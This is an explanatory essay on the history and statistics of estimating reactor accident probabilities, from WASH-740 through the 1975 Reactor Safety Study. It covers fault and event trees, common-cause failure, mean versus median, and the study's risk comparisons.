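# Expert Probabilities of Rare Disasters in Reactor, Flood and Asteroid Policy, and What Carries Over to AI

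## Why regulators put numbers on disasters that have not happened

Some hazards that governments regulate have never produced their worst outcome, or have produced it too rarely for anyone to estimate a rate from past cases. Agencies that license nuclear reactors, set the height of sea dikes or track asteroids must still decide how much protection is enough, which depends on how likely the disaster is. Since the 1950s, engineers, statisticians and expert panels have estimated these probabilities by calculation, by extrapolation from short records and sometimes by judgment alone. Specialists now also give probabilities for catastrophes that artificial intelligence might cause, for which no comparable record exists.

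The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) at first tried to regulate reactors without putting numbers on the risk of accidents. It both promoted and regulated nuclear power until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in January 1975. AEC engineers drew up a list of "credible" accidents and required each plant to withstand them. *WASH-1400*, a short NRC history of reactor risk assessment (Bartel, 2016), explains that the list included loss of the outside electricity supply but not a meteor strike, though one was possible. Calling an accident credible is a judgment about its probability, made without stating a number. Insurers, legislators, other agencies and opponents of nuclear power pressed for the number because they wanted to know how unlikely an "incredible" accident was.

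### Counted frequencies and degrees of belief

When an insurer gives a group of drivers a 5 per cent chance of a claim this year, the figure is a frequency, based on counted claims among thousands of such drivers. A physicist who gives a reactor one chance in a million of a disaster this year has no count of past disasters to use. The physicist's figure is a subjective probability, meaning a person's or panel's degree of belief, though it may rest on good evidence such as the failure rates of valves and pumps. Many of the figures that regulators use combine counted rates for the parts of a system with judgment about how the parts fail together and what the analyst has overlooked.

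Engineers state reactor accident rates per reactor-year, which means one reactor operating for one year. Core damage frequency is the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that severely damage the fuel. Despite its name, it is normally calculated rather than observed. For floods and earthquakes, the usual measure is the annual exceedance probability, the chance that a quantity such as water level or ground shaking passes a given value in a year. If a water level has an annual exceedance probability of 1 in 100, the water has a 63 per cent chance of passing it at least once in a century.

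### What a clean record proves

A long run without accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If accidents happen at random at a constant rate of r per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in N reactor-years is e^(−rN). This chance falls to 5 per cent when rN is about 3. At any rate above 3/N, the chance of at least one accident would have been more than 95 per cent, so statisticians take 3/N as the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate.

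Three hundred reactor-years without an accident therefore rule out only accident rates above about 1 in 100 per reactor-year. If the true rate were 1 in 200, the chance of an accident-free record this long would still be more than one in five. The record fits a rate of one in a million almost perfectly, and a rate of one in a billion just as well. To lower the bound to one in a million, operators would need three million reactor-years without an accident, which would take a fleet of 1,000 reactors 3,000 years. Even then, the bound would apply to future reactors only if they resembled those in the record.

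### Why the average of a doubtful estimate is high

When analysts have too little experience to settle a rate, they give a range. The range is usually lopsided because a rate cannot fall below zero but can exceed the best guess by a factor of ten or a hundred. If five experts put the yearly chance of an accident at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million, the median (the middle value) is 1 in 100,000. The mean (the sum divided by five) is about 1 in 4,500, which is 22 times higher, and nine-tenths of it comes from the most pessimistic expert's estimate.

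Analysts often describe such a range with a lognormal distribution, a bell curve drawn on a scale where each step multiplies the value instead of adding to it. They state its width as an error factor, which is the 95th percentile divided by the median. With a median of 1 in 100,000 and an error factor of 10, the analyst puts a 5 per cent chance on the true rate being above 1 in 10,000. The mean equals the median multiplied by e^(s²/2), where s is ln(error factor)/1.645. It is 1.25 times the median for an error factor of 3, 2.7 times for a factor of 10, and about 50 times for a factor of 100.

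The choice between the mean and the median matters to a regulator because the expected number of accidents in a fleet is the mean rate multiplied by the reactor-years. An agency that quotes the median of a wide distribution will understate the losses it should expect. Greater uncertainty also raises the mean, even if nobody has found a new danger. If the median stays the same and the analyst raises the error factor from 10 to 100, the expected number of accidents rises almost twentyfold.

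### One in a million: WASH-740 and its update

The figure of one in a million entered reactor regulation in 1950, when the AEC's Reactor Safeguards Committee remarked that proof that a disaster had only that probability would dispel its concerns about the plutonium-producing reactors at Hanford in Washington State (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). The committee had been relying on distance for safety. Its formula set the radius of the empty zone around a reactor, in miles, at 0.01 times the square root of the power in kilowatts. This came to five miles for a 250-megawatt reactor, and the formula soon proved unworkable even on Hanford's large reservation.

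General Electric, the contractor that ran Hanford, tried to supply the missing probability. In 1953 its statistics director there proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, examining each link and combining the results. Eight months later the company recognised that it could not obtain realistic accident probabilities. Its staff could not imagine all the paths to failure, and their failure records did not suit the statistical method. Bartel adds that the statisticians did not know the reactors and the engineers did not know statistics. General Electric kept studying how often components and systems failed, hoping to combine the findings into a complete model, but in 1964 its staff admitted that this had not worked either.

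In the mid-1950s, Congress was preparing the Price-Anderson Act, which provided government indemnity for nuclear accidents, and its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked what a major accident could do. Brookhaven National Laboratory did the work for the AEC's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (1957), usually cited as WASH-740. Brookhaven's scientists assumed a reactor of 500 thermal megawatts in which both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed, and estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage. The AEC polled experts for the probability. It reported an "exceedingly low" chance, in the range of one in a million per reactor-year, and conceded that nobody knew the exact value or ever would. Some of the experts had refused to give any number because they thought it would lend credence to the idea that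 the probability could be known.

In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update, and one of its members expected newer safety systems to produce a more favourable answer. The estimated consequences were worse, because reactors had become larger. Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, reports from the agency's files that one early Brookhaven estimate was 45,000 deaths. The Brookhaven team declined to estimate probabilities, citing its lack of expertise and the shortage of data. Clifford Beck, the AEC official in charge, therefore asked a contractor, the Planning Research Corporation, to estimate them, hoping that a low probability would offset the alarming damage figures.

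The contractor's analysts had data from about 1,500 reactor-years of American operation, from plants of various types. They concluded with 95 per cent certainty that the probability of a catastrophe was at most 1 in 500 per reactor-year. This is the 3/N bound, since 3/1,500 is 1 in 500. Wellock points out that such a rate would mean two major accidents a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors, which was not reassuring. The figure was only an upper limit, and the analysts believed that the real chance was smaller, but they had too little data to show how much smaller.

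A second, "quasi-quantitative" estimate combined judgment, failure data and diagrams of the plant's systems, and gave results between 1 in 10^8 and 1 in 10^16 per reactor-year. The higher probability means a single reactor would have one accident in 100 million years, and the lower means one in some 700,000 times the age of the universe. The AEC's regulatory staff judged these estimates useless. All of them lay below the bound of 1 in 500, so they did not conflict with it. But regulators could not use the operating record to distinguish a tolerable reactor from an implausibly safe one, and the judgments meant to fill that gap differed by a factor of 100 million.

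The AEC published neither the damage figures nor the probabilities. A frightening worst case supported extending the Price-Anderson Act but hurt the prospects of new plants. Commissioner John Palfrey told his colleagues in March 1965 that they were in effect calling the risk small enough to impose on large populations but too large for the manufacturers to assume. He argued for publication but later gave way. In June the AEC told the Joint Committee, in a two-page letter without estimates, that major accidents were even less likely than before but could have greater consequences. Walker calls the decision to withhold the figures understandable but inept and ill-advised, since the industry and the critics of nuclear power both knew that the study existed.

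### The dispute over failure to shut down

Until the mid-1960s the AEC could argue that the containment building would hold in the radioactivity whatever happened to the reactor. In 1966 reviewers recognised that the molten core of a large new reactor might breach both the steel vessel and the building around it. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later said that defenders of reactor safety then had to admit that a severe accident was possible and argue that its probability was very small. The argument for licensing a plant therefore came to depend partly on the size of that probability.

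The first hard test concerned emergency shutdown, which engineers call a scram. Reactors regularly undergo disturbances such as a loss of feedwater or outside power. The protection system then stops the nuclear reaction, and if it fails, the core may melt. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, estimated that shutdown failed about once in a thousand demands. At that rate, 1,000 reactors with one disturbance each per year could have about one failed shutdown a year. NRC staff later expected five to eight disturbances per reactor-year that would have serious consequences if shutdown failed.

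The AEC staff also estimated that the shutdown system had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. General Electric's estimate was 2.4 × 10^−15, or about 1 in 400 trillion. Other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain gave values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called General Electric's estimate "nonsense" and complained to his superiors about "fake probabilities".

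Figures as small as General Electric's typically come from multiplying the failure probabilities of separate safeguards. If five safeguards each fail once in a thousand demands, and fail independently, all five fail together once in 10^15 demands. But if a single fire or manufacturing defect can disable all five, and does so once in 10,000 demands, they fail together about once in 10,000 demands, and the shared cause accounts for nearly all of the risk. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Epler had allowed for it in his estimate, and he had a precedent in a West German reactor where a shared defect had disabled the shutdown relays.

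The rival figures also differed in how practical they were to check. By the 3/N rule, 3,000 successful shutdowns in a row would cast serious doubt on a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. At eight disturbances per reactor-year, that would take 375 reactor-years. Confirming General Electric's figure in the same way would take a fleet of 1,000 reactors more than 150 billion years without a failed shutdown.

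The AEC staff's own targets had a milder form of the same defect. The dispute led the staff to spell out an informal goal of one in a million for a major accident, and one in 10 million for any single route to it, such as a failed shutdown. Wellock notes that verifying the smaller number would take generations of operation. In 1978 an NRC task force relaxed the shutdown target to one in a million per reactor-year, according to *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*, a critical history by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. Operating experience gave the industry's case some support. *Anticipated transients without scram*, an article in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, compared models built from component data with the operating record and found that the models predicted significantly more shutdown failures than had occurred. That is good evidence against the more pessimistic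 estimates, but it cannot justify one as low as 10^−15.

### Farmer's curve and Starr's question

A probability is of little use to a regulator without a rule for deciding whether it is low enough. F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear safety expert, proposed one in 1967. He thought it arbitrary to design a plant against a few chosen accidents and ignore the rest, so he proposed examining the probability and consequences of a whole spectrum of accidents. Griesmeyer and Okrent describe his rule in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria* (1981). Farmer drew a line on a graph of how often a release occurs against its size, measured in curies of iodine-131, a volatile radioactive product of fission. Accidents above the line are unacceptable. He also proposed an overall criterion of fewer than 0.01 premature deaths per reactor-year.

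Both axes are logarithmic, and the line slopes down at −1.5, so a release ten times larger must be about 32 times rarer. With a slope of −1, it would need to be only ten times rarer, and large and small accidents would contribute equally to the expected harm. Farmer chose the steeper line because he believed that the public minded one large accident more than many small ones with the same total toll. Later British papers used a slope of −1.

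Farmer's curve limited each accident separately, so a plant with many different possible accidents just under the line could still be dangerous, though Farmer expected only a few to come near it. The curve also measured severity in curies rather than casualties, so the same point on the graph could mean much more harm near a city than in open country. Beattie (1975) estimated the risk to the most exposed member of the public if a reactor conformed to the line, and suggested that it would be negligible. That conclusion assumed that a reactor could be made to conform, which is hard to verify when the frequencies are very small.

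In 1975 another British writer, Bowen, opposed stricter frequency limits for the largest disasters because compliance would be hard to demonstrate. He preferred that operators show with high confidence that they met an ordinary limit. He also observed that after a large accident it would be difficult to tell whether the cause was bad luck or a risk analysis that had been badly wrong.

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked the wider question, "How safe is safe enough?" He used historical statistics on accidents and disease, insurance tables and the benefits of various technologies to derive curves of the risk that society had apparently accepted for a given benefit. By his calculations, nuclear power was safer than almost any other technology. The Union of Concerned Scientists recalls that he and Weinberg also told the public that a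 serious reactor accident was about as likely as an airliner plunging into Yankee Stadium during a World Series game.

Griesmeyer and Okrent point out that this use of past statistics assumes people will keep accepting the risks they accepted before, and that they knew what those risks were when they accepted them. Neither assumption holds in general. The level of a past risk also reflects how much it would have cost to reduce, and whether the people who bore it had less political power than those who profited from it. Starr's comparison was also weak on the nuclear side, because deaths from cars and disease had been counted, whereas the chance of a reactor catastrophe was still a subjective probability on which experts differed by many powers of ten.

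By the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was leaving the most severe accidents, which it labelled Class 9, out of its environmental impact statements because it judged their probability to be 10^−8 and therefore not credible. The new Environmental Protection Agency pressed the AEC to support this claim with more than judgment. In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to calculate accident probabilities from the failure rates of a plant's parts, in the study that became WASH-1400.

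## How the 1975 Reactor Safety Study calculated the chance of a meltdown

In 1970 Mike Gravel, an Alaska senator who had opposed the AEC's nuclear weapons tests in the Aleutian Islands, asked to see the agency's unpublished update of WASH-740. The AEC refused but promised a new study, which led to WASH-1400. Bartel notes that supporters of nuclear power had long wanted to overturn WASH-740, which had given critics an alarming worst case. In 1972 Saul Levine, an AEC official temporarily assigned to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, advised the committee to request a study of the consequences and probabilities of accidents. The AEC had already decided on a study, but the committee's interest led the agency to plan a much larger one.

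WASH-740 had set only an upper limit on accident damage, for use in the debate on the Price-Anderson Act. Rasmussen's team complained in the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the final version of WASH-1400, that many readers had misunderstood such early results. The team wanted a realistic estimate that people could compare with other risks.

Stephen Hanauer, who had called General Electric's shutdown figure nonsense, recruited Rasmussen to lead the study. Rasmussen warned him that the failure data might be too poor for accurate results, and Hanauer said they might have to learn by trying. The study took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. Rasmussen reported only to the commissioners, but the team worked mainly at AEC headquarters, and about ten of its members were AEC employees. Opponents of nuclear power came to see the study as advocacy for the industry.

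### The two plants and the ways to melt a core

The team modelled two plants, each the largest of its type then about to start up. Surry Unit 1 in Virginia was a 788-megawatt pressurised-water reactor, in which pressure keeps the water from boiling as it carries heat from the core to steam generators. Peach Bottom Unit 2 in Pennsylvania was a 1,065-megawatt boiling-water reactor, in which the water boils inside the reactor vessel and the steam drives the turbine. The team extrapolated from these two plants to the 100 reactors it expected to be running by about 1980.

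After the chain reaction stops, radioactive fragments in the fuel go on producing a few per cent of the normal heat, enough to melt the core if nothing carries it away. The team looked for two kinds of accident that could end in melting. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and the emergency cooling fails. In a transient, a disturbance such as a power cut requires the reactor to shut down, and either the shutdown or the later removal of heat fails.

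### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts from a fault and follows what could happen next. If a large cooling pipe breaks, the outcome depends on whether the plant has electric power, whether the emergency cooling works, whether sprays and filters clean the air inside the containment building, and whether the building stays intact. Each of the four either works or fails, so the tree has 2^4, or 16, branches. Analysts can strike out about half of them because the other systems cannot run without power. They calculate the probability of a branch by multiplying the yearly chance of the pipe break by the chance of each failure along the way. The successes hardly change the product because their probabilities are close to 1.

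A safety system may be more likely to fail after another system has failed, so the team let its probability of failure differ from branch to branch. The team also counted partial success as failure. They assumed that a core either melted completely or did not melt at all, because nobody could confidently calculate the conditions in between.

The event tree needs a failure probability for each system, but most of these systems had failed too rarely to calculate one from past failures. A fault tree provides an estimate by working backwards from the failure to its possible causes. The team's example was a loss of electric power to the safety systems. These systems need alternating current to run and direct current for the controls that switch it on, so losing either one causes the failure. An OR gate joins the two causes, and the analyst adds their probabilities. If each has a chance of 1 in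 1,000, the power fails about 1 time in 500. The alternating current is lost only if the outside grid and the plant's diesel generators both fail. An AND gate joins those two causes, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If each failed independently 1 time in 100, both would fail 1 time in 10,000.

Engineers on the Minuteman missile programme used fault trees before NASA adopted them in the 1960s. According to Bartel, the nuclear industry took them up at about the time NASA was backing away from them because the results had large uncertainties. Rasmussen's team had meant to use only fault trees, but found that they worked well for single systems and poorly for several systems that depend on one another. The team therefore added event trees, which it adapted from the decision trees that business analysts use.

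Analysts cannot prove that either kind of tree is complete. Two analysts may draw the same system differently, and each must stop at some point and assume that the remaining branches do not matter. The regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (1974), reviewing the draft of WASH-1400 that November, wrote that such a result is "only as good as human imagination has permitted". Rasmussen's team responded to the general worry about completeness by pointing to 20 years of earlier accident analysis and the thousands of paths it had screened. The team thought they were unlikely to have missed an important accident, but did not claim to have proved this.

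### Failure rates and their spreads

The analyst extends a fault tree downwards until each branch ends in a part or an action whose failure rate is known or can be estimated. Commercial reactors had not run long enough to provide most of these rates, so the team took them mainly from fossil-fuelled power stations, chemical works and other industry, and checked them against nuclear incident reports. Specialists used their judgment to raise the rates for parts that would have to work in radiation and hot steam. Data on human error were sparse, and the team acknowledged that its estimates of human error rates were partly subjective.

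Sometimes the team had no data on how often a part failed in a particular way, so it used the rate for a different kind of failure. One possible accident at Surry required the failure of two check valves, which let water flow in only one direction. According to Atomic Energy Commission reviewers, the team had no data on how often such a valve sticks open or how often its disc breaks. It used the rate at which valves leak in place of the rate at which they stick open, and the rate at which valve bodies rupture in place of the rate at which discs break. The reviewers thought the leakage rate alone could easily be 10 to 100 times too high for this purpose.

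Rasmussen's team therefore gave each rate a range and assumed a lognormal distribution within it. The top of the range was usually 10 or 100 times the bottom, and in a few cases 1,000 times. To carry these ranges through a tree, the team used a Monte Carlo calculation, in which a computer drew a random value for each rate, calculated the probability of system failure, and repeated this with new values. The results gave a median and a 5th and 95th percentile for the system's failure probability. Because the distributions are lopsided, the median for a group of accidents can exceed the sum of the medians for the individual accidents.

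The team defended its rough data by arguing that an estimate of a very small probability can be wrong by a factor of ten and still be useful. It also reported that its results for whole systems closely matched measured values where those existed. This match is good evidence for the estimates for individual systems, most of which failed between 1 time in 100 and 1 time in 10,000, but weaker evidence for the estimates for chains of several such failures, which nobody had observed. The Monte Carlo calculation covered only uncertainty about the input values. It left out most model uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether the trees had the right structure. A review panel concluded in 1978 that the study had understated its uncertainties.

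### One sequence in numbers

One of the leading accident sequences at Surry begins when the outside grid fails and disables the plant's normal way of removing heat. Records suggested that this happened 0.2 times per reactor-year, or once in five years. A backup, the auxiliary feedwater system, must then supply water to the steam generators. Its fault tree gave a failure probability of 1.5 × 10^−4. Operators can still save the core if the grid returns within about an hour, and experience showed that it would not do so one time in five. The chance of a meltdown by this route is therefore

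0.2 × (1.5 × 10^−4) × 0.2 = 6 × 10^−6 per reactor-year,

or about 1 in 170,000.

The middle factor, the chance that the feedwater system fails, depends on whether the grid is working. Surry's two reactors shared an emergency diesel generator, which could serve only one of them at a time. If the grid failed, the other reactor would lose power to part of its feedwater system. With the grid working, the feedwater system's failure probability was only 4 × 10^−5. Using that figure in this sequence would have made the estimated chance of a meltdown nearly four times too low.

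The event tree continues after the core has melted. About half the time, power returns within three hours, soon enough to run the sprays that wash radioactive material out of the air. The team estimated a 60 per cent chance that the containment building would burst under pressure if power did not return in that time. This gives a probability of about 2 × 10^−6 per reactor-year for a meltdown with a large release.

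### Two pumps and the square-root rule

The shared diesel generator was visible on the plant's drawings, so the team could include it in the tree. Many common causes are harder to find, such as a manufacturing defect in two identical pumps or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both. Suppose each pump fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 1 time in 10,000, but if whatever stops one always stops the other, both fail 1 time in 100. The true rate is usually between these two, and an analyst without data on joint failures has to choose a value.

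Rasmussen's team chose the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two extremes. For the pumps, this is √(1/10,000 × 1/100), or 1 in 1,000. In the NRC report's treatment of earthquakes, for example, the team estimated that an earthquake of the size a plant was designed to survive had a 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling any one safety system. Two systems would then fail together with a probability between 10^−6 and 10^−3. The team took 3 × 10^−5 as a reasonable value "in the absence of more precise information", with an uncertainty of a factor of 30 either way, which covers the whole range between the extremes.

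Nothing about how pumps behave requires the geometric mean. It is the midpoint on a scale of powers of ten, but the ordinary average of the same two extremes is about 1 in 200, five times higher. The rule also implies, though the analyst may not have intended it, that the more reliable the equipment, the smaller the share of its failures that come from a common cause. When one pump fails, the rule implies that the other fails too in one case out of 10 if the pumps each fail 1 time in 100, but in only one case out of 100 if they each fail 1 time in 10,000. This may be true of some equipment, but a design error could just as well be the main remaining cause of failure in a very reliable pump.

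Adding a third pump shows the problem more clearly. The extremes become 1 in a million and 1 in 100, and the rule gives 1 in 10,000, a tenfold improvement over two pumps. But if one failure in ten comes from a defect shared by all three pumps, they still fail together about 1 time in 1,000, so the third pump barely reduces the risk.

The AEC staff's review describes a case of this kind at Surry, where auxiliary feedwater ran through three parallel lines and workers tested the pumps every month. The draft gave a 1 in 100 chance that workers would leave the valves on one line closed after a test. It put the chance of finding all three lines closed at 3 × 10^−5, after cutting it to a third because inspections might catch the error. The reviewers complained that the team had not said how it linked the three mistakes, but the square-root rule gives the same figure. The chance of all three mistakes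 is 1 in a million if they are independent and 1 in 100 if the first always leads to the others. The geometric mean of these extremes is 1 in 10,000, and a third of that is about 3 × 10^−5.

The reviewers instead considered how the workers might behave. A worker who had left the first line closed might well repeat the mistake on the second, which looked the same, so they put the chance of that at 1 in 10. The third line had a steam-driven pump with a different appearance and test procedure, so they returned to 1 in 100. Their answer was 3 × 10^−6, ten times lower than the team's. This method gives a reason for each number that others can dispute, but the numbers were still judgments. In March 1979 an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted a reactor core. The backup pumps failed to work at the start of the accident, which Bartel attributes to an unauthorised maintenance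 procedure. One failure at another plant cannot establish a rate, but it is evidence against the reviewers' belief that the team had been too pessimistic about such errors.

### The estimate and the accidents behind it

The August 1974 draft put the core melt frequency, an early form of core damage frequency, at about 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year. The final report gave an average of 5 × 10^−5, or 1 in 20,000, based on estimates of 6 × 10^−5 for the pressurised-water reactor and 3 × 10^−5 for the boiling-water reactor. The team thought the true value would almost certainly not exceed 3 × 10^−4, or about 1 in 3,300. For a fleet of 100 reactors, the central estimate meant a 1 in 200 chance of a meltdown each year.

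The study's estimate of the chance of a meltdown was 50 times the one in a million that people in the industry had often quoted. Much of the earlier debate had concerned the sudden break of a very large pipe, which designers had built the emergency cooling to handle. The team found that such breaks contributed little to the chance of a meltdown, as its median estimates for Surry show.

| Starting fault at Surry | Chance of the fault per reactor-year | Chance of a resulting core melt per reactor-year |
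|---|---|---|
| Large break (hole wider than 6 inches) | 1 × 10^−4 | 3 × 10^−6 |
| Medium break (2 to 6 inches) | 3 × 10^−4 | 6 × 10^−6 |
| Small break (½ inch to 2 inches) | 1 × 10^−3 | 2 × 10^−5 |
| Loss of the outside grid | 0.2 | 6 × 10^−6 |
| Failure of two check valves | 4 × 10^−6 | 4 × 10^−6 |
| Rupture of the reactor vessel | 1 × 10^−7 | 1 × 10^−7 |

Small breaks contributed most to the chance of a meltdown because they were ten times as likely as large ones, and the high-pressure cooling they required was hardly more reliable than the low-pressure cooling used for large breaks. After any break, operators had to realign the emergency cooling by hand once its first supply of water had been injected. The chance of failure at that stage depended largely on how likely they were to make a mistake. Human error, testing and maintenance were important in about half of the safety systems the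 team analysed.

The check valves matter more than their place in the table suggests, because their failure dominated the largest releases at Surry. They separated the main cooling circuit, at 2,250 pounds per square inch, from emergency piping designed for 600. If both valves failed, the emergency piping would probably burst outside the containment building and give the radioactive material a direct path to the air. Operators had no way to notice that the first valve had failed, and the team calculated that testing each valve monthly would make the accident about 20 times less likely. The method thus identified a useful precaution for a plant's owner, whether or not the accident's estimated probability of 4 × 10^−6 was right.

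At Peach Bottom, transients accounted for almost all of the estimated chance of a meltdown, and pipe breaks added very little. The study expected the plant to need about ten shutdowns a year. It put the probability that the systems for removing heat afterwards would fail at 1.6 × 10^−6 per shutdown, or about 2 × 10^−5 a year. It put the probability of failing to stop the chain reaction at about 1.2 × 10^−6 each time, which adds roughly 1 × 10^−5 a year. This second probability was 500 million times General Electric's earlier figure but about 800 times lower than Epler's.

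The operating record was too short to confirm the total. The team counted almost 2,000 reactor-years of commercial and military operation without an accident that affected the public, and inferred that the rate should be below 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year. The 3/N rule gives a slightly weaker bound of 1 in 670. Only about 200 of those reactor-years came from commercial reactors of the type studied. No fuel had melted in those reactors, and their record alone gives a bound of 1 in 67. The upper limit of 1 in 3,300 therefore depended on the trees and on the team's argument that small accidents should come before large ones, and no small ones had happened.

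### What the AEC's own reviewers disputed

The regulatory staff called the study a significant breakthrough and agreed that the risk was very low, but they believed its estimate of the chance of core melting was substantially too high. They thought the team had overstated the frequency of pipe breaks by a factor of at least 10 and perhaps 100, because its data came partly from refineries and chemical plants whose owners did not build or inspect pipes to nuclear standards. The staff also counted maintenance periods at ten boiling-water reactors over 17 reactor-years. In this small but relevant sample, two backup cooling systems appeared to be out of service for about an eighth of the time the team had assumed.

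Other criticisms suggested that the study had understated the risk. The team had let the failure rates of identical parts vary together, but it still treated each failure as an independent random event. The reviewers objected that one design or manufacturing error could disable all the parts at once, as had already happened in shutdown systems, so they believed the calculated failure probability for those systems was too low. They also said the study had not analyzed earthquakes thoroughly enough to justify leaving them out. Finally, they identified an accident in which a control rod is ejected from a boiling-water reactor because workers have not properly replaced a support. They put its probability at about 10^−7 but thought it might be important because its consequences would be severe.

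The reviewers also warned that a fire in a cable room could disable many systems together, and asked for this to be discussed. In 1975, before the final report appeared, a large cable fire broke out at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. Rasmussen's team had judged on qualitative grounds that fires were unimportant. After the fire, it made a quick calculation from the damage and estimated the chance of a meltdown caused by fire at about 1 × 10^−5 per reactor-year, a fifth of the total from all other causes. The team considered this within its existing uncertainty and kept its conclusion, though it conceded that a calculation based on one fire might not apply widely. This supports the reviewers' point about imagination, since the team calculated the risk from fire only after one had occurred.

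One objection was that the team reported medians rather than means, which the staff estimated would be about twice as high. The final figures support that estimate if the upper limit of 3 × 10^−4 is the 95th percentile of a lognormal distribution. The error factor, the ratio of that limit to the median, is then 6, and the mean is 1.8 times the median, or about 1 in 11,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, 100 reactors would have a meltdown about every 110 years on average, compared with every 200 years at the published median of 1 in 20,000.

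## The study's comparison of reactor risk with everyday risks

An estimate of one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years is hard to interpret on its own, so the final report of WASH-1400 came with a 12-page Executive Summary that compared reactor accidents with air crashes, fires, lightning and other familiar dangers. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a review the NRC commissioned, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) call the summary by far the most widely read part of the study among the public and policy makers.

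### The charts and the press release

The NRC's Executive Summary has three logarithmic charts. Two show how often various disasters kill more than a given number of people, and the third does the same for property damage. The line for 100 nuclear plants runs far below those for fires, explosions, dam failures, air crashes, earthquakes and hurricanes, and close to the line for meteorites. A table gives some of the values.

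| Cause | Chance per year of 100 or more deaths | Chance per year of 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Air crash | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Fire | 1 in 7 | 1 in 200 |
| Explosion | 1 in 16 | 1 in 120 |
| Toxic gas | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Hurricane | 1 in 5 | 1 in 25 |
| Earthquake | 1 in 20 | 1 in 50 |
| Meteorite | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 100 reactors | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

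Rasmussen's team concluded that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. For events that kill 1,000 or more people, the ratio is 500 for air crashes, over 8,000 for explosions and about 15,000 for the four man-made causes together.

Another table gives each person's yearly chance of death by cause, using statistics for 1969. Motor vehicles killed 55,791 Americans, or 1 in 4,000, and lightning killed 160, or 1 in 2 million. The last row puts the chance of death from accidents at 100 reactors at 1 in 5 billion. At that rate, there would be about one death every 330 years among the 15 million people living within 25 miles of a current or planned reactor site.

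The team wrote that it had made no judgment on whether this risk was acceptable. The NRC was less reserved in its press release of October 1975, which is excerpted in a policy statement that Hendrie (1979), then the NRC's chairman, sent to Congress. The NRC repeated the figure of 1 in 5 billion for a person living near a plant, and said that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce "fatal accidents" than non-nuclear human activities. The second claim went beyond the study, whose ratio applied only to accidents with many deaths.

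### Starr's argument and Ramey's section

Wellock traces the comparison to Chauncey Starr, who complained that overcautious experts had produced a generation of "nuclear hypochondriacs". Starr hoped his comparisons of risks and benefits would win the public over. In 1971, the AEC first planned to redo WASH-740 with probabilities, partly to make such comparisons possible.

James Ramey, an AEC commissioner and passionate supporter of nuclear power, saw an opportunity for public relations and added a section to the plan comparing nuclear with non-nuclear risks. The staff explained that people accepted risks every day, many of them precisely known, from cars, aeroplanes and lifts, and that the section would put reactors in this context. The section later became the Executive Summary.

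Ramey was also nervous about what Rasmussen might find. "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," he remarked in January 1973. He agreed to a full study that May, after Rasmussen roughly estimated that the worst case would kill 1,400 people promptly and happen once in 10 billion years. Rasmussen had not yet done much of the fault-tree work when he gave that estimate. The AEC had therefore planned the comparison and expected a favourable result before anyone had calculated the risk.

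### Counted disasters beside calculated ones

The figures for car and lightning deaths came from records. No American commercial reactor had ever had an accident with a significant release, so every point on the nuclear line came from a model. Parts of the other lines were also calculated, because some of the events they covered, such as a meteorite killing 1,000 people, had never been observed. Several reviewers of the 1974 draft asked the team to correct the marks showing where each line passed from experience to extrapolation, but Lewis and colleagues report that the team did not.

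The notes under the charts gave error ranges, but these made the comparison look firmer than it was. According to the notes, the probability of a nuclear accident could be five times higher or lower than the estimate, while the probability of the largest recorded natural and man-made disasters could be five times higher or 20 times lower. A reader would conclude that the team knew the chance of an accident that had never happened more precisely than the chance of the largest disasters on record.

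The commercial operating record alone could rule out only meltdown rates above 1 in 67 per reactor-year. The team estimated the chance of an accident that kills 100 people at 1 in 10 million per reactor-year, about 150,000 times lower, and only the model supported the difference. Even so, a large error would not necessarily change the ranking for prompt deaths. If the team had underestimated the chance of such accidents by a factor of 100, other causes would still be about 100 times more likely to kill large numbers of people.

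### Later cancers and contaminated land

The charts counted only deaths within about a year of an accident, which left out deaths from the cancers that radiation causes over the following decades. In a footnote, the team explained that it had no data on the delayed effects of other accidents and so could not compare them. But most people who die in an air crash die at once, while a reactor accident may kill most of its victims years later.

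By the team's own figures, counting the fatal cancers from one possible accident makes the expected death toll more than 150 times larger. The team estimated that an accident with a chance of 1 in a million per reactor-year would cause 170 additional fatal cancers a year among 10 million exposed people, or about 5,000 deaths if that rate lasted for 30 years. A fleet of 100 reactors would have such an accident about once in 10,000 years, which averages half a death a year. Prompt deaths average only 0.003 a year, based on a yearly risk of 1 in 5 billion for each of 15 million neighbours.

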